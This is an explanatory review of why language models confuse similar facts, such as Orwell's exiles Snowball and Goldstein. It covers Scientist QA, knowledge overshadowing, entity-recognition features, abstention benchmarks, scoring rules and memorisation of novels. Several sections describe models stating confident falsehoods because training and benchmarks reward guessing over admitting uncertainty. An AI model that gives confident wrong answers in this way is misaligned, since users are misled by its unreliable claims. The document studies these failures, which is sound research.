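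This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the prompt doesn't favour one candidate over another. In the example, the words "*Animal Farm*" would not make Snowball a more likely answer. Under that assumption, the answer would depend almost entirely on frequency.

Hu and colleagues also offer a less extreme version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each combination by up to a factor B. The wrong combinations are then certain to outweigh the right ones only if they are more than B² times as frequent. For example, if the title can at most double or halve a weight, B² is 4, so a three-to-one advantage in frequency no longer guarantees the error. The mathematics therefore shows when frequency could overwhelm the evidence in a question, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does in practice.

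### Telling similar scientists apart

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues built Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. They took profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages, removed the names and selected the pairs whose fields, awards, education and positions were most alike. Google's Gemini then wrote a short biography that fits both scientists in a pair, followed by a fact that rules out one of them.

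In one question, the model had to choose whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten was the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten. In one version of the test, the model received only the question and the two names, and in another it also received both profiles. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had won the prize.

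| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors with both separate answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 78% |
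| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 53% |

Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% when the models were given only the scientists' names, but were at most 3.38% when profiles were supplied, with no errors in six of the eight settings. The models can evidently compare two scientists when given the facts. This is easier than recalling the facts, because Gemini wrote the questions from the same profiles, which may also have helped its own score.

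The last column shows that, depending on the setting, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Claude with low thinking answered both correctly for 76% of the items but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. In every setting, the model had answered both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of its errors.

These figures probably overstate how much the models knew. The separate questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed independently would get both right a quarter of the time. But guessing is unlikely to explain all of the errors, because extra reasoning cut Claude's error rate by about three-quarters and DeepSeek's by a similar amount, presumably by helping the models use facts they already had. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 and slightly worsened Gemini's result.

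When a model got just one of the separate questions wrong, it chose the wrong scientist more often if it had missed the fact that rules that scientist out than if it had missed the fact that confirms the right one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking chose wrongly in 46% of cases when it missed the fact that rules out the wrong scientist, and in 32% when it missed the confirming fact. The direction was the same in all eight settings. For the running question, this suggests that a model needs to know both that Snowball is in *Animal Farm* and that Goldstein is not.

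At least one of the eight settings failed on 1,489 of the questions, but all eight failed on only 10. Even 10 is far more than would be expected if the settings made independent errors at these rates, because all eight would almost never fail on the same question. The models may share misleading associations on those questions, as Hu and colleagues argue, though a few faulty questions could also explain the result.

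The problem extends beyond scientists to athletes, musicians and buildings, where GPT-5.2 got 11.4% of 1,500 similar questions wrong. Hu and colleagues didn't test novels or their characters. They also found that Scientist QA errors are hard to detect without outside evidence, partly because the models are often confident when they are wrong.

### Fame is not the cause

Hu and colleagues found that, in every setting, models made fewer errors on questions where the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist than on the rest. One might expect the opposite if frequency drives these errors. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, according to a score based on the length of each scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links.

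| Setting | Errors when the wrong scientist was more famous | Errors when the wrong scientist was not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 17.40% | 34.19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning | 34.69% | 41.25% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 8.20% | 13.52% |

Fame itself is therefore not the cause. The pattern most likely arises because models have learned more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out as answers. A model is more likely to have learned that Einstein won a Nobel Prize than which awards went to a scientist few people write about.

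Zhang and colleagues define P by counting statements that share the question's wording, and Hu and colleagues count how often a candidate occurs with a particular relation. Strictly, then, neither account predicts a simple preference for famous answers. Einstein can be far more famous than Witten without appearing more often in sentences about the Gibbs Lecture. Similarly, the overall popularity of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* should matter less than how often writers connect exile and sabotage with Goldstein.

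Hu and colleagues suggest that these specific associations explain the errors. This is reasonable, but they couldn't count the associations because they had no access to the models' training data. Their results are evidence against fame as the cause, but don't confirm that the associations are responsible.

Fame does seem to matter when models compare sizes. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for each length separately. The separate figures led to the right choice more often than the direct answers did, so these models too were failing to use facts they had. Their direct answers were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular one. Popularity is a useful clue to size because people write about tall mountains and large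 cities, but it is a much poorer clue to who never won a particular prize. The order of the two names had a larger effect than popularity in every model.

Scientist QA can't show whether relative length also matters, because Hu and colleagues didn't vary it and L is hard to define for their questions. The question about Witten has 49 words, seven of which state that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which gives an L of 7. But only the word "never" separates the candidates, and counting that word alone gives an L of 49.

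### Books that people discuss together

The key-task theorem applies most naturally to candidates that rarely appear together in the training data. The model has little chance to learn which one suits which context, so it relies on how common each is. Orwell's two famous novels fit this assumption poorly, because critics, teachers and students often compare them.

Hu and colleagues expect such comparisons to help. To predict the next word of an essay on Orwell's scapegoats, a model has to learn that Snowball belongs to *Animal Farm* and Goldstein to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The title in a user's question could then activate that distinction and shift the balance between the candidates.

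A different account suggests that comparisons could also do harm. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to associations between pieces of the prompt and pieces of the answer. The pieces are subsequences, meaning tokens that occur in a given order but not necessarily side by side. For a piece s of the prompt and a piece o of the answer, the strength of the association is:

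Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the answer | s in the prompt) / P(o in the answer)]

If "Goldstein" appears in 1% of all answers but in 5% of answers to prompts containing "*Animal Farm*", then Ψ is log 5, or about 1.6. If we assume for simplicity that the pieces act independently, the associations add up like the signals in the earlier scores, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this by having OLMo 7B complete the name of a successful singer born in New York, starting from "El". A correct answer is Elvis Crespo, but the model may continue with "Elton John", who was born in England. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* gives no reason to choose Elton John, but it makes his name more likely because he wrote songs for that film. Similarly, asking for the exile "in *Animal Farm*, not *Nineteen Eighty-Four*" could make the model more likely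 to name Goldstein, who is in the second book.

To find which parts of a prompt caused an error, Sun and colleagues replaced parts at random and looked for the tokens that kept producing the same false output. They then searched OLMo's training data for documents containing those tokens and measured what share also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the tokens triggered the error. The correlation is strong, but it covers only errors the researchers already knew about and leaves out cases where similar associations caused no error.

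Essays about Orwell might tie the two books together. Suppose 100 documents mention *Animal Farm*, of which 60 name Snowball and 5 name Goldstein. Adding 50 essays that compare the two exiles raises Snowball's share from 60% to 73% and Goldstein's from 5% to 37%. Snowball is then only twice as common as Goldstein, down from 12 times.

The counts don't capture how the essays use the names, which is what Hu and colleagues expect a model to learn. A sentence that assigns each exile to the correct book should help a model separate them, while a list of Orwell's themes that mentions Trotsky, Snowball and Goldstein together is more likely to make it confuse them. Neither group of researchers measured how these kinds of writing affect answers to questions about fiction. Training otherwise identical models with and without passages that compare the exiles would test this directly.

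### Whether larger models conflate more

According to the law of overshadowing, R rises with model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common patterns. A higher R doesn't mean that larger models make more errors overall, because R covers only one wrong answer and is relative to how well the model learned the common fact.

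The following invented figures show how R and the overall error rate can move in opposite directions:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Names Goldstein for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (RR) | 40% | 95% |
| Names Goldstein for *Animal Farm* (HR) | 20% | 57% |
| R | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Names Snowball for *Animal Farm* | 30% | 42% |
| All errors about *Animal Farm* | 70% | 58% |

The smaller model often gives names that fit neither role. The larger one has learned more about both exiles and is right more often, but in nearly all its remaining errors it confuses the two.

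The evidence that R itself rises with size is also weaker than the formula suggests. In the 2024 random-token experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested five sizes of Pythia, a family of models built to the same general design. Average R was 77% for the smallest model (160 million weights) and 82% for the largest (2.8 billion), but the three sizes in between were within half a point of each other. At a popularity ratio of 100, the smallest model had a higher R than the largest. Much of the apparent effect of size comes from comparing Pythia with other families, such as Llama and Mistral, which differ in more than size.

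Larger models recall more facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for academic references on 24 topics and scored the accuracy of each reference's details. Among 16 open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, model size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues that, within one family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

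Smith and colleagues' explanation for the improvement also suggests that models should mix related facts less. A model has to store more facts than it has independent directions in its hidden states, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. The typical overlap between two facts is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available, so quadrupling N would halve it. They offer this argument to motivate their formula, not to prove it, and their quality score doesn't distinguish a reference that combines two real papers from one that is wholly invented.

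A model's size can also affect how well it uses the facts it has learned. Lehmann and colleagues found that models with 32 billion weights used their own figures more when those figures were reliable, while models with 7 or 8 billion weights didn't. Some of the smaller models recalled the figures better than much larger ones but still made worse choices. Asking the models to reason before answering narrowed the gap.

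On this evidence, a larger chatbot should be less likely to get the question about *Animal Farm* wrong. If it does get it wrong, it is more likely to answer "Goldstein" than a random name, because it has learned to associate Goldstein with Orwell.

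## Why the chatbot answers instead of saying it does not know

A chatbot that is unsure who was exiled in *Animal Farm* could abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Chatbots do abstain on some questions, and researchers have found part of the mechanism. Whether a chatbot abstains depends partly on whether the model recognises the name in the question, which is a poor guide to whether it can answer correctly.

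### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Many of those directions have a recognisable meaning.

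Some directions were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones, whether the name belonged to a film or a city. "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men* activated known-entity directions, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men* activated unknown-entity ones.

To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden state while the model was running:

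new state = old state + α × direction

Researchers asked the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model normally refused to answer some of them. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing that direction from the model's weights reduced them sharply. Strengthening the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, but it could still cause a hallucination. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer after the change.

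The added directions were about twice as large as the hidden state, so this was a forceful intervention, and its effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction is better evidence that the model normally uses it. Recognition also affected recall. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction made later layers attend less to the name, even a familiar one, and strengthening the known-entity direction made them attend more.

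Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, which they describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, but features for familiar entities suppress this refusal. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name and declined to answer. When they artificially activated its features for known answers, it said that he plays chess.

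The same mechanism may explain a mistake about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name one of his papers, or to say if it didn't know one, and it named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal, but couldn't recall any of his papers.

### Why famous books are a difficult case

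Under Ferrando and colleagues' definition, *Animal Farm* would count as known to any model that could name its author and publication year. The model might still be unable to identify who was exiled, because recognition applies to the book as a whole and the question is about one detail.

Orwell's two titles and Goldstein's name are all very familiar, so a question about either novel should suppress the default refusal, and doubt about one character may not be enough to bring it back. This is an inference, since neither group of researchers tested novels, but the reply about Karpathy follows the same pattern. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes a related case in which the model, in Arabic, places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Entity-recognition features could still be used to steer its answers, so an entity can evidently be familiar to a model even when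 the stored fact about it is wrong.

A model's internal state partly reflects uncertainty about a particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had answered, rightly or wrongly, and examined its hidden state just before each answer began. One direction in that state distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that if one wrong and one right answer are picked at random, the wrong one scores higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same direction also responds to statements of uncertainty, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

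The model had answered all of these questions anyway. Another forum post, *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, points out that a model doesn't necessarily use every signal that researchers can read in it. The post lists three possible reasons why a model might answer despite internal signs of uncertainty, including that people seldom write "I don't know" in the text that models learn from, and that later training on human ratings may favour any answer over none.

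### Why training rewards a guess

Adam Kalai and colleagues develop this argument more fully in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that errors first arise in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and persist because most tests reward guessing.

The argument about pretraining compares writing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. Imagine a test with equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones. A language model can take this test by calling a statement true whenever it gives that statement a high enough probability. If the model often misjudges statements, it must also write false ones:

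rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

A model that misjudges 10% of the statements would therefore produce false statements at least roughly 20% of the time. The full formula includes corrections, which are small if the questions have many more wrong answers than right ones and the model is well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct.

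Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, shows that a calibrated model should get such facts wrong at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should make up about a fifth of the birthdays it gives. This holds even if the training data contains no errors.

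This result hardly applies to Snowball, whose name appears in many summaries of *Animal Farm*. Kalai and colleagues also allow for errors that come from a model's own limitations, which fits the confusion of two books better. But their theory doesn't predict which wrong name the model will give, or show that a finished chatbot has to hallucinate. A chatbot that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, and developers can train a model to abstain more often.

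Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several widely used tests that score this way, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for programming. Developers who choose the models that score best on such tests will tend to choose models that guess.

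The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model how confident it should be before answering. For a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a calibrated model scores best by answering when its confidence exceeds the target and abstaining otherwise. The table shows this rule for a model that is 70% sure that the exile in *Animal Farm* is Goldstein, and for one that is 95% sure.

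| Scoring rule | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 70% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 − 0.30 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.90 |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | 0.70 − 0.30 × 9 = −2.00 | 0.50 |

A model with 70% confidence in its answer should give it if there is no penalty for errors or if the target is 0.5, but should abstain if the target is 0.9. At a target of 0.5, the wrong answer "Goldstein" would lose a point, but the model would average 0.40 points per question over many questions if it were right on 70% of them.

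The model that is 95% sure should answer "Goldstein" under all three rules. A penalty discourages only low-confidence answers, which is the proposal's main weakness in preventing conflation. The models that Hu and colleagues tested on similar scientists were often confident when they chose the wrong scientist.

A change in scoring also has no effect unless developers train for the new score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied training rewards directly. They note that rewarding a reasoning model only for right answers often makes it worse calibrated and more likely to hallucinate on other kinds of question. In their alternative, the model gives both an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1:

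reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The wrong answer "Goldstein" gets a reward of −0.49 if the model states a confidence of 0.7, but only −0.01 if it states 0.1. Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved both accuracy and calibration. It trains the model to state its confidence in a guess rather than withhold the guess, which many users might find more useful than a refusal.

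### Questions that should not be answered

*AbstentionBench*, the test that produced the reply about Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*, provides more evidence that rewarding right answers discourages abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A question may be unanswerable because it has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on personal opinion, is out of date, leaves out necessary information or doesn't make clear what the user wants. The researchers created unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting the information needed to solve ordinary problems.

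The main measure was recall, or how often the model abstained when it should have. Pointing out a false premise counted as abstaining. A small language model judged the replies. It was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between models don't mean much.

Questions that confuse two books most closely resemble questions with false premises. When asked why Goldstein quarrelled with Napoleon, a chatbot has to notice that the two characters never meet, and recognising both names doesn't help with that. Kirichenko and colleagues found that false premises were difficult even for Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the two best models on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions, but not on the benchmark as a whole. Among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights, size made almost no difference to average recall.

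To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this kind of training usually focuses on. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and on one set of mathematics problems it abstained less. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer.

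Kirichenko and colleagues also followed an open model, Tülu 3, through its later training. Training on example replies, and then on pairs of replies with one marked as better, mostly improved abstention. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made abstention worse. This is what we would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right, and it is stronger evidence than a list of how benchmarks are scored.

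The question about *Animal Farm* does have an answer, however, and reasoning can help a model find it. With extra reasoning, Claude and DeepSeek made far fewer errors about similar scientists. The same training could therefore make a chatbot more likely to name Snowball, and less likely to answer "I don't know" when it can't produce the name.

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier. Adding instructions that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often when they should have, without causing many unnecessary refusals. The researchers doubt that such instructions address the underlying problem.

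### How often current models guess

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

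The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so all figures below are from version 1.1.

The test's best-known figure is its "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

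hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not what share of its answers are false. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a target of 0.5.

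| Model and setting | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published ones. For example, Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 79 − 67 = 12% wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. The figures for Opus and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum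 effort.

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. If a new version correctly answers 25 of the questions the old one declined, the rate doubles to 20/25, or 80%, although the number of wrong answers is still 20.

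News reports sometimes miss this distinction. Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The figure probably refers to the model's medium setting, for which Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4%. Voss also indicates that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Its wrong answers would then make up at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the remaining 55%).

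Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable leads 67 to 54. With the nine-point penalty for a target of 0.9, Fable would score roughly −29 and Carbon about 16, although both might answer differently if told about the penalty.

Carbon's rate rises from 4% at its medium setting to 11% at high. This could mean that more reasoning leads it to guess more, as *AbstentionBench* would suggest, but one model is not much evidence. The test also counts a wrong answer the same whether the model made up a name or took a real one from a related subject.

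## What models know about novels and history, and where they mix them up

Language models have memorised nearly all of some famous novels, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The main studies of memorised books give no figure for *Animal Farm*.

### Memorised novels

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, took short passages with only one character's name in them from 571 works of fiction, hid the name, and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill it in. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have scored 0.6%. On *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, GPT-4 scored 57% and ChatGPT 30%. Among books still in copyright, GPT-4 scored higher only on the first *Harry Potter* novel (76%).

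*Animal Farm* isn't among the 50 in-copyright books on which GPT-4 scored highest. GPT-4 scored 7% on the last books on that list, so it either scored no higher than that on *Animal Farm* or wasn't tested on it. The researchers left out books with fewer than 100 suitable passages, and *Animal Farm* may be too short to have that many.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could reproduce the exact wording of books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated the test until the end of the book. A model that gives every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted any probability above 0.1% as evidence of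 memorisation.

By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Passages that it would reproduce at least one time in four covered 54% of the book. But the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, and most of the 14 models had memorised little of most of the 200 books tested. *Animal Farm* wasn't one of the 200, but the researchers' file of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* included selections from Orwell's other writing, which Llama had also memorised well.

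Commercial chatbots can memorize as much. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counting only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. They tested four models on 13 books, which again did not include *Animal Farm*, and most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less.

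### Reciting a book and knowing its plot

A model that can recite a novel won't necessarily answer questions about it well. Cooper and colleagues' test cued the model with the 50 tokens before each passage. A question about the exiled rival in *Animal Farm* gives the model none of Orwell's wording, and no single passage contains the whole answer. Snowball's expulsion comes in chapter 5 and the accusation of sabotage at the end of chapter 6. The model must have learned the connection in training, perhaps from a plot summary, because it can't search its weights for both scenes as a reader would search the book.

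Experiments also show a gap between identifying a novel and recalling its characters' names. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) gave models passages from 20 novels. GPT-4o named the author and title of 92.3% of the English passages, but filled in a missing character's name in only 38.6%. Part of the gap may come from the format, since chatbots are trained more on answering questions than on filling in blanks.

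Knowing a book also helped GPT-4 with some questions more than others. When Chang and colleagues asked it to date passages, it missed the year of publication by an average of 0.6 years for the books it knew best and 14.5 years for those it knew least. It could date a passage by recognising the book and recalling when it was published. Estimating how much time passes within a scene requires attention to the scene itself, and the researchers found no clear advantage for memorised books on that task.

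A model can also reproduce details of a plot without reproducing the text. Ahmed and colleagues printed part of GPT-4.1's attempt to continue *A Game of Thrones*, the first novel in George R. R. Martin's fantasy series. None of its output was close enough to the book's text to count as a match, but it had the right character, Ser Waymar Royce, fighting the right enemy in the snow. In GPT-4.1's version, Royce whispers "For the Watch". In the novel he shouts "For Robert!", and "For the Watch" is what the mutineers say as they stab Jon Snow four books later. The line may come from that scene, although any member of the Night's Watch might plausibly say it.

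A model can answer a question about a plot correctly by guessing. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play, uses five separate tests to check whether models already know a story: recognising its opening, filling in a name, continuing the text, predicting the ending and identifying the story from its title. If a model predicts an ending that is conventional for the genre, the study doesn't count that as memory.

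### Whose names turn up in the wrong book

The mistakes in these tests are more relevant than the scores to the confusion between Goldstein and Snowball. In *OWL*, models gave the right author but the wrong title about 10.6% of the time, often by choosing the wrong *Harry Potter* book. This resembles mistaking one Orwell novel for the other, except that books in a series share characters and a setting.

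Characters' names make this kind of mistake much less likely. When Srivastava and colleagues masked the one name in each English passage, the models' average accuracy at identifying the passages fell from 63.8% to 33.6%. Asking whom Squealer blames for the ruined windmill therefore probably gives a model a better cue than asking about an "exiled rival". The name "Napoleon" might work less well, since the French emperor also went into exile.

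Chang and colleagues examined where wrong names come from. They made two equal-sized lists, one of names associated with the books GPT-4 knew best and one of names associated with the books it knew least, and looked at the models' errors on all the other books. They measured the difference as:

log [P(name from a well-known book | error) / P(name from a little-known book | error)]

The result was 1.37 for GPT-4 and 1.34 for ChatGPT. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a wrong answer was nearly four times as likely to come from the first list as from the second.

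This suggests that models would misplace characters from a well-memorised novel such as *Nineteen Eighty-Four* into other books more often than the reverse, which fits knowledge overshadowing. But the models were instructed to guess even when uncertain, and names from famous books may be more common in the training data. The passages also didn't name the book, whereas a user who asks about *Animal Farm* does, and the title is the strongest clue that Goldstein is the wrong answer.

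### Anakin Skywalker's friend Spock

In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 18,000 interview questions designed to make models place characters from films and plays in stories where they don't belong. One question asked Anakin Skywalker, from *Star Wars*, how his friendship with Spock had influenced him during the Clone Wars. Spock is a character in *Star Trek*, but the model playing Anakin called him "a wise mentor and a trusted ally". Another question asked Gobber, the blacksmith in *How to Train Your Dragon*, about his wedding to Queen Elsa from *Frozen*. The model described a meeting on a winter's day and a ceremony with dragons overhead.

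In both cases the user introduced the wrong character, and an instruction to stay in role may lead a model to accept that character even if it could correctly state that Spock isn't in *Star Wars*. The replies show that a model will elaborate on a mixture of two stories, but they are weaker evidence that it would mix them up unprompted.

A different error in the same study looks more like a failure of recall. The researchers asked a model playing Harry Potter, on his first evening at Hogwarts, what he made of a look from Professor Snape. The question contained nothing false, but the model described Snape's guilt and true loyalty, which Harry discovers only at the end of the series. It had moved a fact from one part of the story to another. A model playing Napoleon early in *Animal Farm* might similarly accuse Snowball of wrecking a windmill that the animals have not yet built.

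Sadeq and colleagues split each reply into short statements and checked each statement against the script. The Fact Score is the share of statements that the script supports. A correct denial, such as Anakin saying that he never met Spock, counts as supported. The score covers every kind of unsupported statement, so it doesn't measure how often models confuse one fictional world with another.

Their remedy, RoleFact, first retrieves relevant parts of the script and drafts a reply. It keeps every statement the retrieved text supports. For each remaining statement, it asks the model several times whether the story supports it, and keeps the statement if the model answers yes at least 60% of the time. It then rewrites the reply without the rejected statements, and can correct the user's question if that caused the problem.

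The table shows results for the questions designed to mix worlds. The middle column is for a stricter method that deletes everything the retrieved text doesn't support.

| Model | Ordinary role-play | Retrieved facts only | RoleFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B: Fact Score | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna 7B: supported facts per reply | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B: Fact Score | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
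| Llama 3 8B: supported facts per reply | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5: Fact Score | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5: supported facts per reply | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

These averages imply that GPT-3.5's unsupported statements fell from roughly 2.4 to 1.4 per reply. In interviews about particular scenes, timing errors like the one about Snape fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies.

RoleFact restrains the model's parametric knowledge but also depends on it. The same knowledge that can place Spock in *Star Wars* supplies many of the correct details. When the researchers made the prompts anonymous, so that GPT-3.5 couldn't easily draw on what it knew about the story, RoleFact's score dropped from 0.72 to 0.56. Removing the retrieved text instead lowered it to 0.58.

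Repeatedly asking the model the same question can miss a conflation like Goldstein's. If a model consistently names Goldstein as the exile in *Animal Farm*, and the retrieved pages don't mention the exile, the claim will pass the vote. The models are also old by now, so these results can't show whether current chatbots are better at rejecting Spock, though they may well be.

### Historical facts

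Most tests of models' historical knowledge draw on expert databases or examinations, because researchers have no single text to check answers against, as they do with a novel. HiST-LLM, a benchmark from 2024, uses part of the Seshat Global History Databank, a collection of coded facts about past societies. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), it contains 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that seven models from OpenAI, Google's Gemini family and Meta's Llama family answered between 33.6% and 46% of HiST-LLM's multiple-choice questions correctly. This was better than guessing but well below expert level.

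The models did better on earlier periods, and the stronger ones did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. The benchmark paper suggests that models extend what they know about well-documented societies to less familiar ones. For example, a model that has often read about Rome's standing army might assume that a lesser-known kingdom of the same period had one too. That would be a conflation, but a wrong multiple-choice answer doesn't show whether the model conflated the two societies or guessed blindly.

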